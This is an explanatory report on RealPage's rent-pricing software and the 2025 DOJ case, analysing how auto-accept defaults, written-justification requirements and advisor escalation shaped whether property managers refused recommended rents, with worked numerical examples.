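# Auto-accept defaults and override friction in revenue-management software

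## How pricing software recommends a price and how a person accepts or refuses it

Revenue-management software forecasts demand for a product and recommends or sets its price, usually every day. Airlines used it first, followed by hotels and shops, and American landlords began using it for apartments in the early 2000s, according to RealPage, a Texas company that is the largest vendor of such software for rental housing. A person usually makes the final decision. The owner of an apartment building often hires a management company, whose property manager reviews the recommended rents and decides what to do with them.

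Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026) estimates that by 2019 pricing software covered about a quarter of the buildings and 34% of the apartments in a data set of 50 large metropolitan areas. It infers which management companies had adopted the software from old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles. Regulators took up the design of these systems because several competing landlords used the same software. The amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) alleged that these landlords shared private data and aligned their rents through it. RealPage settled the federal case, and a judge approved the terms in 2026. The settlement requires no admission of wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

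### One building, one night, one morning

Much of the public detail about RealPage's two main systems, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), comes from that complaint. It gives only one side's account and describes the software before the settlement restricted the data RealPage may use, but its outline of the daily cycle matches RealPage's own published description.

In a hypothetical example, a building has 150 apartments with three floor plans. A floor plan is a group of apartments with similar features, such as floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The landlord defines the groups, and the software prices each group before it prices individual apartments. Yesterday the rent for the one-bedroom plan was $2,000.

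Overnight, AIRM forecasts how many apartments in the building will become vacant over the coming period and how many lease applications will arrive. It does this by applying numerical weights to the building's latest records. RealPage's engineers fitted these weights to millions of past leases and refit them three or four times a year. AIRM then compares actual leasing with predicted leasing. If it forecast six new one-bedroom leases by today and the building has signed nine, it recommends a higher rent because demand is above the forecast. It would have recommended a cut if the building had signed only three.

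The software calculates separately how far to move the rent. It estimates a demand curve for the floor plan, which shows how many leases the building would get at each possible rent. If the curve shows ten leases over the next month at $2,000, nine at $2,030 and eight at $2,060, and the building has eight apartments to fill, the software recommends $2,060.

The Department of Justice alleged that the software would recommend a price change even for a building whose leasing was on track, if rents at competing buildings had moved. RealPage says instead that the building's own supply and demand determine the direction of a change, and that pooled outside data only help determine its size.

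The software runs each night, and in the morning the property manager finds one recommended rent for each floor plan. For both new leases and renewals, she can accept it, keep the previous day's rent, or override it with her own.

Her decision settles the floor plan price, which is not yet a rent that anybody pays. The software derives the price of each apartment from it by adjusting for amenities such as a view or a washer, for how long the apartment has stood empty, and for the date on which the lease would end. The last adjustment exists because a landlord does not want too many leases to expire in the same month, when the empty apartments would compete with one another. The result is a grid of rents, one for each combination of move-in date and lease length. For one apartment and a twelve-month lease, the sums might run like this:

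| | Manager accepts | Manager keeps yesterday's rent |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan price | $2,060 | $2,000 |
| Top-floor view | +$40 | +$40 |
| Empty for 45 days | −$25 | −$25 |
| Lease would end in a crowded month | +$30 | +$30 |
| Rent quoted to the applicant | $2,105 | $2,045 |

The three middle rows are the same in both columns. A refusal changes the base but leaves the software's adjustments in place. As the Department of Justice pointed out, a landlord who overrode every recommendation would therefore still quote rents that the software had shaped.

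### Acceptance, override, default, friction

A manager accepts a recommendation by using the recommended price and overrides it by using any other price. Keeping yesterday's price instead of the recommended one is also a refusal, even though the manager enters no new number. RealPage used a looser rule for its statistics, counting a recommendation as accepted if the final floor plan price was within 1% of it. In the imaginary building, any price from about $2,039 to $2,081 would count, so a manager who deliberately typed in $2,045 would be recorded as having accepted.

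A default is what the software does if the user takes no action or changes no setting. Suppose the software recommends raising a one-bedroom rent from $2,000 to $2,060 and nobody opens the dashboard that day. Under one default the rent stays at $2,000 until someone acts, and under another the software publishes $2,060 unless someone stops it. The manager has the same right to refuse in both cases. Defaults also include the product's initial settings, such as whether it puts recommendations into effect automatically, an option RealPage calls auto-accept.

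Friction is the time, effort or social difficulty that a design attaches to one choice and not to another. In the complaint's example, a manager could accept all her recommendations at once but had to write a justification for each one she declined. Screen layout can also create friction. Calder-Wang and Kim reproduce a dashboard from a RealPage presentation that gives the manager two choices, "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates". Accepting completes the task, while reviewing requires further work. Even small delays can add up over a year. If a refusal takes five minutes longer than an acceptance, a manager who refused the recommendations for all three floor plans every day would spend about 90 extra hours a year doing so.

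### What exactly the person approves

Human approval of prices can mean accepting each one or only setting limits in advance. Airbnb, the short-stay rental platform, has offered both arrangements using the same pricing model. Price Tips, launched in June 2015, showed hosts a suggested price that they had to accept by hand. Smart Pricing, launched that November, changed prices automatically within limits the host had set, so a host might never look at the price for a particular night. According to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing to make it easier for hosts to adopt the recommendations in bulk.

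A person can also hand pricing over to software without approving any prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants set prices for a firm and could use an algorithm for help. One group received recommendations and could override them at any time. In the other group, participants who chose the algorithm gave it every price decision until the period ended, so they decided only whether to use it.

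The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the laboratory. If the limits are so wide that no recommendation ever falls outside them, the manager in effect approves nothing. A manager who clicks through a list of prices without reading it approves them in name only.

### Why a manager who can refuse rarely does

Vendors stress that customers are free to refuse a recommended price. RealPage says on its product page *Smarter Revenue Management for Multifamily Operations* that customers "always have the final say", and RealPage (2024) stated that it never punishes them for declining. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why a person who can refuse would seldom do so. The advice may be good, refusing may be burdensome, or the displayed number may have changed her mind.

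There is decent evidence that the software's advice is often good, at least for the landlord. Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that used pricing software with similar buildings that did not, between 2005 and 2019. During the 2008 to 2010 recession, the users cut rents and filled more apartments than the others. During the 2014 to 2016 recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies, as one would expect if the software helped managers respond to the market faster. But because the study compares whole buildings over whole years, it cannot show that a manager was right to accept a particular recommendation, or that she would have done worse by refusing more often.

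Sometimes a manager should clearly refuse the recommendation. RealPage lists road construction, apartments that are not ready and a new complex going up across the street as things a manager may know about but its model does not take into account. Following the recommendation in these cases would be over-reliance, which means accepting advice when one's own information should have led to a refusal. RealPage has warned customers that agreeing with the model 100% of the time may be a sign of using it badly.

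A manager may accept a price she thinks is wrong because refusing it takes effort. If she would have charged $15 a month less, and she is right and the apartment sits empty, the owner bears most of the consequences. To refuse the price, she has to spend five minutes typing and perhaps make an awkward phone call. A little friction can be enough to make her accept it, because she does the work of refusing and the owner gets most of the benefit.

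In the remaining case, she does not think the recommended price is wrong, but she would have if she had made her own estimate before seeing it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's later estimate toward it. Before opening the dashboard, she might have said $2,010. After seeing a recommendation of $2,060, she thinks $2,040 is about right and the remaining $20 is hardly worth disputing, so she accepts the price without noticing that it influenced her.

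Making it quicker to refuse a price would help a manager who is accepting recommendations against her judgment, but it would do little for one whose judgment has already shifted toward the recommended price, since she has no wish to refuse. If the recommendations are good, making refusals easier might lead to worse prices.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

An obvious way to measure how managers use pricing software is the share of its recommendations they accept. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models the final price as the recommended one with probability *p*, and otherwise as the price the human prefers. Both *p* and the preferred price depend on the circumstances of the day. If *p* is 1 the human has delegated everything, and if *p* is 0 the algorithm has no influence. This is a reasonable description of the outcomes, but *p* does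 not show why the human accepted or refused a recommendation. The model also assumes that the human's preferred price does not depend on the recommendation, which rules out anchoring.

A slightly richer model shows the difficulty. Let *r* be the recommended price and *m* the price that the manager would have chosen without seeing it. Seeing *r* moves her a fraction *w* of the way towards it, so the disagreement she still feels is (1 − *w*) × |*r* − *m*|. Suppose that accepting a price she disagrees with bothers her in proportion to the square of that remaining gap, with a constant *k*, and that refusing costs her a fixed amount *c*. She then accepts whenever

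|*r* − *m*| ≤ √(*c*/*k*) / (1 − *w*)

Suppose a manager is immune to anchoring (*w* = 0) and her refusal cost puts the right-hand side at $20. If the recommendation is within $20 of her own price on half of all mornings, she accepts 50% of the time. If it is within $40 on 90% of mornings, her acceptance rate could rise to 90% through better forecasts that halve every gap between *r* and *m*, a refusal cost four times as high, or an anchoring effect that moves her halfway to the displayed number (*w* = 0.5). Even if better forecasts cause the rise, it is good news only if her own price was sensible, because her price and the model's can match and both be wrong.

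Published acceptance rates are far from perfectly measured. RealPage's question-and-answer page calls it "common and expected" for landlords to follow 80 to 95% of recommendations. The company later said, as Multifamily Dive reported, that users of AIRM and YieldStar accepted under 50% for new leases, while the attorney general of Washington, D.C., had alleged that landlords followed the suggested rents more than 90% of the time. Bisnow's *The Widely Used Algorithm Helping Apartment Landlords Jack Up Rents* reports, from former employees' accounts to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, that 90% of managers adopted the suggestions. Calder-Wang and Kim, citing the same ProPublica investigation, report that managers accepted them 80 to 90% of the time. The first figure is a share of managers and the second a share of decisions, and it is not clear that everyone quoting these numbers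 has distinguished the two.

The complaint, which has the most carefully defined figures, reports that under the 1% rule landlords nationally accepted between 40 and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final floor plan prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The Department of Justice read the wider bands as a sign of influence that the official rate misses. It may be right, but the bands are a weak test because they can include refusals. In the imaginary building, the manager who keeps yesterday's $2,000 price when the software recommends $2,060 is 2.9% away, so her refusal falls within the 5% band. Had the recommendation been $2,015, the same refusal would have fallen within 1% and counted as an acceptance.

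The acceptance rate can also understate the software's influence. Suppose the manager accepts Monday's recommendation and refuses Tuesday's by keeping Monday's price. Her acceptance rate may be as low as 50%, yet the rent on both days is one the software recommended. According to the complaint, the rate also does not capture the cumulative effect of acceptances over time.

A log of recommended and final prices is not enough to separate the explanations. Researchers could ask managers for their own price before showing them the software's, which would reveal *m*. They could make refusal easier for some managers without changing the recommendations, and see whether acceptance falls. They could also count how often a manager accepted on mornings when she knew about something missing from the model's data, such as the new complex across the street.

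## Bulk acceptance, written justifications and pricing advisors at RealPage

The amended complaint of January 2025 also describes what it took to refuse a RealPage recommendation. The Department of Justice and ten states based this account on RealPage's training material, its internal guidance and the testimony of landlords' employees. RealPage disputed the allegations and asked the court to dismiss the case. In the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Response in Opposition to Defendant RealPage’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025), government lawyers replied that a court deciding such a motion must take the allegations as true, without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. The department had also opened a criminal investigation, which it ended in December 2024, according to Inman's *RealPage sues Berkeley California over rental algorithm ban* (2025). RealPage settled the civil case before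 trial, so the daily procedure described in the complaint remains an allegation, though a specific one.

### The morning review

Property managers allegedly had until 9:30 each morning to review the day's recommendations. They could accept several or all of them in one step, but they had to refuse each one separately and write "specific business commentary" on it, even to keep the previous day's rent.

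The property manager's refusals and reasons then went to a pricing advisor, a RealPage employee who reviewed the landlord's pricing. Within an hour, the advisor accepted the prices they both agreed on and passed any dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss. Some landlords handled this review themselves, and their managers' refusals could go to an in-house revenue manager certified by RealPage.

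| | Manager accepts | Manager refuses |
|---|---|---|
| By 9:30 a.m. | Accepts any number of floor plans in one step | Keeps yesterday's rent or enters her own, one floor plan at a time |
| Written reason | None | One for each floor plan |
| Within the next hour | Advisor accepts the price | Advisor reviews the refusal and the reason |
| If the advisor disagrees | | Regional manager takes up the dispute |

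The extra work grows with the number of recommendations the manager rejects, so it is greatest when a single outside fact casts doubt on all of them. Suppose the city closes the street outside a building with twelve floor plans, and the manager thinks every recommended increase is now too high. She could accept all twelve in one step, but to reject them she has to make twelve entries and write twelve commentaries, most of them identical. She has to do it again the next morning, because the software issues new recommendations every night and still has no data on the closure.

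According to the Department of Justice, a client complained to RealPage that the design was meant to persuade people to take the recommendations, "almost like we made it hard to do anything but". This is one client's opinion, and the department did not report how long it took to refuse a recommendation or how many managers gave up trying.

### What counted as a good reason

RealPage allegedly told managers that preferring another price was not enough reason to override a recommendation. They had to cite something the model could not account for, such as nearby construction or renovations in the building, and their commentary had to show a "strong sound business minded approach".

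The rule makes some sense. Suppose a manager has signed few leases for three weeks and wants to cut the rent by $40. The software has already accounted for those three weeks of leasing records, so cutting the rent further because of them counts the same evidence twice. A street closure is different because it will affect future applications but does not yet show up in the data. For most overrides, a reviewer is right to ask what information the manager has that the model lacks.

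But a manager can have a legitimate objection that fails this test. She may have heard several visitors hesitate over the two-bedroom rents, which is real information but hard to write down as a business fact. Or she may doubt the model's inputs. When a building or floor plan had too little leasing history, RealPage filled the gap with data from a "surrogate", a similar building nearby. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at more than 80% of its buildings, according to the complaint. A manager who thinks the surrogate is a poor match has no missing fact to report.

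Owners are also entitled to act on their own preferences, such as accepting lower rents to keep a building full. RealPage holds that such preferences belong in the settings. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) explains that a landlord who wants very high occupancy can configure the software to recommend lower rents. On this view, the owner chooses the strategy once, and the daily review deals only with surprises.

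One case in the same document fits this division badly. After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, displaced households looked for apartments, and many landlords voluntarily capped their rents. RealPage lists this as an example of landlords applying knowledge that the model lacks. The storm was a fact outside the model, but it increased demand, so a higher rent would have been the correct recommendation for a landlord who wanted the most revenue. The landlords capped rents because they did not want to charge what the market would bear. Under the alleged rule, a property manager who gave that reason would have been stating a preference.

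Although RealPage warned against agreeing with the model every time, the alleged procedure required managers to explain only the recommendations they rejected. A manager could accept a bad recommendation without giving a reason, even on the day a new complex opened across the street.

More careful review would not necessarily have made pricing more independent. According to the complaint, in September 2021 a property manager at Cortland, one of the landlords the government sued, obtained rents for two- and three-bedroom apartments from two competitors. The manager wanted this information to decide what to do with recommendations from YieldStar, RealPage's older system. The justification rule encouraged managers to bring outside knowledge to these decisions, and in this case that knowledge was competitors' prices.

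### Why disputes over direction went to the manager's boss

According to the complaint, an advisor could escalate any refusal if he disagreed with it or with the reason given. The department singled out disputes over direction, such as when a property manager wanted to cut a rent that the software recommended raising. A manager of RealPage's advisors told a client in a training session that the advisor would "stop the process and reach out to our partners", meaning the property manager's supervisors.

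Managers who dispute the size of a recommended rent change disagree with a different part of the calculation than managers who dispute its direction. In the imaginary building, the software recommends raising the one-bedroom rent from $2,000 to $2,060 because leasing is ahead of the forecast. A manager who would rather charge $2,045 agrees that demand is strong but wants a smaller increase. A manager who wants $1,940 thinks demand is weak, so she is rejecting the forecast. Either she knows something important or she has misread the market, and both possibilities are worth discussing with her.

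RealPage and its clients seem to have worried mostly about the second possibility. Company material quoted in the complaint describes the software as a way to curb landlords' instincts to cut prices dramatically in a weak market. The client in the training session agreed that the system was useful because it stopped property managers from acting on their emotions.

A manager with empty apartments might well cut rent too soon, but a cut can also make financial sense. Lowering a $2,000 monthly rent by $60 costs the owner $720 over a twelve-month lease. An empty apartment costs the owner about $67 a day, so the cut pays for itself if it fills the apartment eleven days sooner. Whether it does depends on local demand, which the software estimates from leasing records and the manager judges partly from the people who come to look.

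The Department of Justice objected to the check because price cuts of this kind are how landlords compete for tenants. As described, the rule would also have caught a manager who wanted to raise a rent that the software recommended lowering. The department gave examples only of managers seeking cuts, and its account of the procedure omits the number of disputes in either direction and the rent that applied while a dispute was open. If the process stopped during a dispute, the previous day's rent presumably stayed in place, and a manager asking for a cut would have had to wait until somebody senior agreed.

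Escalation adds a burden that is harder to measure than the time spent typing a justification. A manager who refuses a price knows that a RealPage employee may take the matter to her boss, so she may refuse only when she is sure of winning. That could make the remaining refusals better on average, but it could also lead her to accept some prices she would have been right to refuse.

However, the regional manager worked for the landlord. If the complaint is right about the procedure, RealPage could escalate a disagreement, but the landlord's own staff decided the outcome. Many companies make junior employees justify unusual prices to a superior. It was less usual for the vendor that recommended the price to decide which refusals the superior should review.

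The advisor could also be reviewing a competitor's prices. The department alleged that in at least 683 zip codes, one RealPage advisor was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords, and that RealPage took no steps to avoid this even if the buildings competed. Two rival managers who wanted to cut their rents in the same week might therefore have had to persuade the same advisor. The allegation concerns assignments and does not establish that an advisor used one landlord's refusals in a conversation with another.

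### How often managers accepted

If refusing was so burdensome, one might expect managers to have accepted nearly everything. The Department of Justice reported otherwise. Its figures measure the distance between the recommended floor plan price and the final one:

| Distance from the recommendation | Share of final floor plan prices | Matching range if the software recommends $2,060 |
|---|---|---|
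| Within 1%, which RealPage counted as acceptance | 40–50% on average, for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023 | $2,039 to $2,081 |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% | $2,009 to $2,111 |
| Within 5% | More than 85% | $1,957 to $2,163 |

By RealPage's own measure, at least half of the final prices for new leases differed from the recommendation by more than 1%, so managers did not approve prices almost automatically. This figure, which comes from the government's own pleading, is the best evidence in the case that human review was more than a formality.

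The 45% acceptance rate does not show that the friction had no effect, because there is nothing to compare it with. With a bulk refusal button and no commentary, managers might have accepted the same 45% of recommendations, which would mean the design hardly mattered, or only 25%, which would mean it mattered a great deal. The rate is also an average across all landlords, so it could come from managers who each accept about half the time or from a mix of managers who accept nearly everything and managers who accept almost nothing. It also does not separate prices that a person accepted from those that RealPage's auto-accept setting let through.

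The three bands hint at friction, if they describe the same set of prices. Between 40 and 50% of prices lie within one percentage point of the recommendation. The next 1.5 points add only 10 to 20%, or 7 to 13% per point, and the 2.5 points after that add more than 25%, or more than 10% per point. The share of prices per point is therefore highest near the recommendation, drops sharply and then stays roughly level. This shape would appear if refusing a recommendation took a fixed amount of effort, because a manager would accept a rent that seemed $15 off but refuse one that seemed $80 off. It would also appear if managers usually chose between the recommended rent and yesterday's, and few entered their own numbers.

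The department thought the 1% rule was too narrow because it treats acceptance as all or nothing. A manager who takes most of a recommended increase has largely followed the recommendation, but the rule can count that as a rejection. A RealPage employee had made a similar point, explaining that the gap between the recommended and final prices was a more useful measure of adoption than a count of acceptances and rejections.

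The gap is more informative, but it needs a benchmark, because a manager who keeps yesterday's rent can also end up close to the recommendation. A better measure would be how much of the recommended change from yesterday's rent the manager made.

Partially accepting a recommendation could still raise rents, even when the final rent falls outside all three bands. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, gave a hypothetical example in its comments on the proposed settlement, in which a vendor recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord knows that its rivals have probably received similar advice, so it can safely raise its rents by 10%. On a $2,000 apartment, the recommendation is $2,400 and the final rent is $2,200, more than 8% below it. Under all three measures, every landlord would have refused the recommendation, even though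 rents rose by 10%.

Nobody has shown that this happened. The example depends on each landlord expecting the others to respond, and an acceptance rate can't confirm or exclude that expectation. But the example does explain why the government's case did not depend on managers accepting every recommendation. The department alleged that landlords had agreed to use the software as RealPage designed it, reviewing its recommendations daily and setting their rents through it.

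### What a refusal left in place

The clearest example of an adjustment that still applied after a refusal is lease expiration management, the feature that adds the $30 surcharge to a lease ending in a month when many others expire.

When many apartments are due to become available twelve months from now, the software raises the price of a twelve-month lease relative to an eleven- or thirteen-month one. The manager who kept the floor plan price at $2,000 therefore quoted $2,045 for twelve months, but would have quoted $2,015 for an eleven- or thirteen-month lease that ended outside the crowded month.

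According to the complaint, this adjustment could only raise prices. The software did not discount leases that would end in a month with few expirations, although a landlord might want to encourage such leases. The software made the adjustment after the manager had decided on the floor plan recommendation, so rejecting that recommendation did not affect the adjustment.

The more serious allegation is that the software also counted leases due to expire at competing buildings for landlords who used a setting called "market seasonality", which RealPage strongly recommended. The department concluded that private information about competitors' supply would influence a landlord's rents even if the landlord overrode every recommendation. That conclusion holds for landlords who used the setting, but the adjustment for other landlords came from their own leases, which is a much weaker ground for an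 antitrust complaint. The department did not estimate how many dollars the feature added to a typical rent.

RealPage's 2022 question-and-answer document appears to conflict with this. It states that the software "does not consider or have visibility into availability (supply) at other properties". The rest of the sentence refers to recommending rents, so RealPage may have meant only the floor plan recommendation and not the later adjustment for each apartment. If it meant the whole process, either the document or the complaint is wrong. The settlement made no finding on the question.

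### RealPage's account of how freely clients refuse

RealPage has given different answers over time about how often clients follow its recommendations. In October 2022 the range was 80 to 95%. In June 2024 RealPage gave no number but said that customers accepted recommendations at "widely varying rates" far below what its critics had alleged. RealPage (2025) put the figure at less than 50% in a statement issued that April, when it sued Berkeley, California, over an ordinance restricting rent-setting algorithms.

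The last figure agrees with the complaint but the first does not, although the complaint's average covers 2022 and the five years before it. The 2022 document did not define "follow", and if it meant, for example, "within 5%", the government's own figure of more than 85% would fall inside the range. It's also possible that 80 to 95% was the rate RealPage wanted, not one it had measured. *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the law firm Lieff Cabraser filed for renters that same month, gives that reading some support. It alleged that RealPage told landlords they had to accept at least 80% of the time for the service to work best, and that landlords could reject a price only through an "onerous process". This too is an allegation, and its number is close enough to the one in RealPage's document that both may come from the same advice.

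RealPage used both acceptance rates to argue that landlords exercised their own judgment. In 2022 it presented 80 to 95% as a sign that landlords combined the software with their own expertise, since the rate was below 100%. In 2025 it presented less than 50% as evidence that they decided their own rents. An undated RealPage product page still contains the 2022 passage.

RealPage has been more consistent in saying that customers are free to reject its recommendations than in saying how often they do. It maintains that customers "always have 100% discretion" to reject a recommendation and that it never punishes them for doing so. The alleged procedure does not directly contradict either claim, because it includes no fee or loss of service for a refusal, and the landlord, through its regional manager, had the final say in a dispute.

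RealPage's customer is the landlord, but the person using the software is usually an employee. A landlord can have complete discretion while its property manager has to write a paragraph for every refusal and may have to defend it to her boss. Some landlords may have wanted this as a way to control their staff. The settlement's rule also refers to the landlord. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), it bars RealPage from obstructing a landlord that wants to refuse a recommendation.

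RealPage's marketing reflects the same split between the company that buys the software and the people who use it. The product page with the older acceptance figure promises users "full control" and lists "daily advocacy for revenue and oversight of recommendations" among the services of RealPage's advisors. Another undated version of the page keeps the promise of full control but omits the line about advocacy and oversight.

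## RealPage's auto-accept setting

YieldStar and AIRM also had an auto-accept setting, which put recommended prices into effect without anyone's approval if the change stayed within certain limits. The burden of refusing a price therefore applied only to recommendations that waited for someone's decision.

The Department of Justice described the setting in three paragraphs of its complaint, quoting RealPage's internal guidance and training material. This material is better evidence of what RealPage taught its advisors than of what its clients did.

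### Limits and partial acceptance

By default, auto-accept allowed a rent to change by up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week. In the imaginary building, the recommended increase from $2,000 to $2,060 is exactly 3%, so it would take effect automatically. The landlord could change the limits or turn the feature off.

Ordinary auto-accept did not act on a recommendation outside the limits, so a person presumably had to deal with it. A landlord could also turn on partial auto-accept, which moved the rent as far towards the recommendation as the limit allowed. In the complaint's example, the daily limit is 4%, the software recommends a 5% increase and the rent rises by 4%. For a $2,000 rent, the settings compare like this:

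| Setting | Software recommends $2,060 (+3%) | Software recommends $2,100 (+5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-accept off | Manager decides | Manager decides |
| On, 4% daily limit | $2,060 automatically | Manager decides |
| On, 4% daily limit, partial acceptance | $2,060 automatically | $2,080 automatically |
| On, 0% limits | Manager decides | Manager decides |

Under ordinary auto-accept, the limit flags large changes for a person to review. Partial auto-accept instead starts making those changes automatically, so the limit only slows them down. Losing that review matters because a large change can be a sign of bad data or of an event the model cannot account for.

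The Department of Justice did not say whether the manager heard about the remaining 1%, or what time the automatic price took effect. If it took effect after the 9:30 review, the manager had a chance to stop the change, but if it took effect overnight, she would have had to reverse a rent that applicants might already have seen.

Partial acceptance also complicates RealPage's acceptance rate. Suppose the software recommends $2,100 and the default limit stops the rent at $2,060. The final rent is 1.9% below the recommendation, so it would count as a refusal under the 1% rule even though nobody rejected the recommendation. With a 4% limit, the rent would reach $2,080 and count as an acceptance. The limits may therefore have produced some of the refusals reflected in the national acceptance rate of 40 to 50%, which would make that rate weaker evidence of human review. The government didn't say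 how many landlords used partial acceptance, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How advisors allegedly introduced it

RealPage's guidance for setting up a new client allegedly told staff that auto-accept "should be confirmed as 'on' with parameters in place". At that point the client has not yet seen how good the recommendations are and depends on RealPage's staff to configure the product. The setting then tends to stay on, because turning it off requires somebody to notice it, form an opinion about it and perhaps defend that opinion to an advisor. A property manager hired a year later may not know that anyone chose it.

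The same inertia applies to the 3% and 8% limits. Few landlords have a firm reason to prefer 3% to 2% or 4%, so landlords would often keep RealPage's numbers. Those numbers also shape later discussions. A landlord at 3% who hears a proposal for 5% is likely to think about the extra two percentage points, and less likely to ask whether a $100 increase should happen without anyone reviewing it.

According to AIRM training material quoted in the complaint, RealPage aimed to introduce auto-accept and build enough trust that clients would "let auto accept run with very wide parameters", which the material equated with accepting all recommendations. A landlord that widens its limits once has fewer recommendations to review from then on. If it raises its daily limit from 3% to 10%, for example, the software accepts a 6% increase automatically, and nobody notices unless they look for it.

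Success under narrow auto-accept limits is poor evidence that wider ones will work. A mistaken change of 1% or 2% seldom does visible harm, so months of small changes show little about how the model performs when it recommends 10%. The landlord also stops collecting the evidence it would need, because a manager who no longer reviews small changes doesn't compare them with the rents she would have chosen. She may never notice that the software keeps making the same mistake.

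RealPage allegedly trained its advisors to hold an "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted wider limits, or to give them a "refresher on short term vs long term goals". This makes it socially uncomfortable to leave a setting alone, which is normally the easiest thing to do. A charitable reading is that a client who pays for recommendations and blocks most of them is wasting money, and a good advisor should point that out. Still, "accountability" implies that the client has fallen short, when it may just want a person to look at its rents. The complaint mentions no similar conversation with clients whose limits were too wide.

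RealPage has publicly warned against agreeing with the model every time, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of very wide auto-accept limits. A landlord could set such limits and still have its manager override one price in ten, but she would have to seek out prices that the software no longer held for her approval.

If a landlord did not want auto-accept, advisors allegedly learned to persuade it to turn the feature on with 0% limits. No price change could qualify under those limits, so the effect was the same as leaving the feature off. According to the Department of Justice, the purpose was to have the landlord already using auto-accept, so that the advisor only had to persuade it to widen the limits.

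The method works as a default because it changes the landlord's starting point. Before, a person approved every price, and giving that up might have required a discussion with the building's owner. Afterwards, going from 0% to 1% only adjusts a feature the landlord already uses. The change lets a $2,000 rent move by at most $20 a day, which hardly seems to need a meeting. RealPage's guidance also had advisors ask whether a client who was "not ready to use auto acceptance" was ready for revenue management, which turned reluctance about one optional feature into doubt about the whole purchase.

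The training material shows what RealPage wanted, but not how often the method worked. The government alleged that "a significant number" of landlords effectively handed their pricing to RealPage through auto-accept or other settings, but it gave no count, no typical limits and no share of rent changes that went through without review. Even a count of clients with the feature turned on would not show how many had effectively handed over their pricing, because it would include any landlord with 0% limits who still reviewed every price.

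The best-documented user is Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords. In January 2018 its director of revenue management gave her counterpart at Willow Bridge, a competitor, the company's standard auto-accept settings, including its daily and weekly limits and the days of the week on which it used the feature. The limits would have shown Willow Bridge how quickly Greystar's rents could change without an employee's approval. The Department of Justice cited the exchange when it announced its case against the landlords.

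### How fast and how far a rent could move

The default limits sound modest, but they apply to a rent that changes every day. Suppose a landlord leaves them in place with partial acceptance turned on, and the software keeps recommending rents far above the current one. Starting from $2,000, the rent would rise like this:

| | Rent | Change that day or week | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $2,060 | +3% | +3% |
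| Day 2 | $2,121.80 | +3% | +6.09% |
| Day 3 | $2,160 | +1.8% | +8% |
| Days 4 to 7 | $2,160 | None | +8% |
| End of week 2 | $2,333 | +8% | +17% |
| End of week 3 | $2,519 | +8% | +26% |
| End of week 4 | $2,721 | +8% | +36% |

On the third day, the weekly limit allows an increase of only about 1.8%, and the rent then stays the same until the next week's allowance begins. Without the weekly limit, seven full daily increases would add 23% in a single week.

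The 36% is an upper bound, not an observed increase. Reaching it would require the recommendation to stay ahead of the rent for four weeks while nobody intervened. The fastest increase by a single landlord in the complaint was much slower. That landlord told RealPage it had raised rents by more than 25% in the eleven months after adopting YieldStar, an average of about half a percent a week, or roughly $9 on a $2,000 rent. The complaint does not say whether the landlord used auto-accept. But if the increase was spread evenly, it would never have come near either default limit, so the limits would not have drawn anyone's attention to it.

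The bound also depends on how the software measures a week, which the complaint does not state. If the limit compares today's rent with the rent seven days ago, rent can rise by no more than 8% in any seven-day period. If the limit resets every Monday, rent could go from $2,000 to $2,160 between Friday and Sunday and reach $2,333 by Wednesday, a rise of almost 17% in six days. A four-week period that began midweek would then touch five calendar weeks, and the upper bound would be 47%.

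The limits therefore control how fast the rent changes, not the level it reaches. If the software's recommendation settles at $2,100, partial acceptance under auto-accept takes the rent to $2,100 and no further, so the landlord depends on the model to prevent an excessive rent. The government objected that the model had a floor for recommended rents but no firm ceiling. It would not recommend less than the lowest rent among comparable buildings, after some smoothing, but it could recommend more than the highest.

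The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines auto-accept to include limits on decreases as well as increases. If the default limits applied equally in both directions, four weeks of maximum cuts would lower the $2,000 rent to about $1,433, though the alleged floor would probably stop the fall much earlier. Another feature, which RealPage called the governor, allegedly also held back cuts. The software recommended the day's best price when the model calculated that it would bring in more revenue than the day before, and the recent average rent when it calculated less. Even symmetrical limits on auto-accept would let through more increases than cuts if the recommendations already favored increases.

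The alleged "sold-out" mode most clearly shows the difference between ordinary and partial acceptance. Once a floor plan reached the landlord's target for leased apartments, the software recommended the highest rent at comparable buildings, even if some apartments were still empty. If that recommendation were $2,400, 20% above the current rent, ordinary auto-accept with default limits would leave the decision to the manager, who might well think $2,400 far too high. Partial acceptance would raise the rent to $2,160 by the third day, $2,333 by the tenth and $2,400 on the fifteenth, if the recommendation did not change.

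RealPage had at least considered changing this mode because it caused large increases and volatile prices, and AIRM sometimes capped a recommended increase at 5%. A 5% cap would not slow the rise in this example, since auto-accept's own limit is lower. For a landlord that had widened its daily limit to 5% and its weekly limit to 20%, the cap could even split the jump into recommendations of $2,100, $2,205, $2,315 and $2,400, each a small enough step for ordinary auto-accept to approve.

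The settlement later required the user to set the limits individually, but the calculation is the same if a landlord enters 3% and 8% itself.

### What a manager gains from it

The argument for auto-accept is that daily pricing creates many small decisions. A manager of ten buildings with six floor plans each would receive 60 new-lease recommendations every morning, not counting renewals. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take two hours. If 50 of them changed the rent by 1% or less, accepting those automatically would leave twelve minutes for each of the other ten. A manager who has to handle all 60 by hand is more likely to approve them without reading them.

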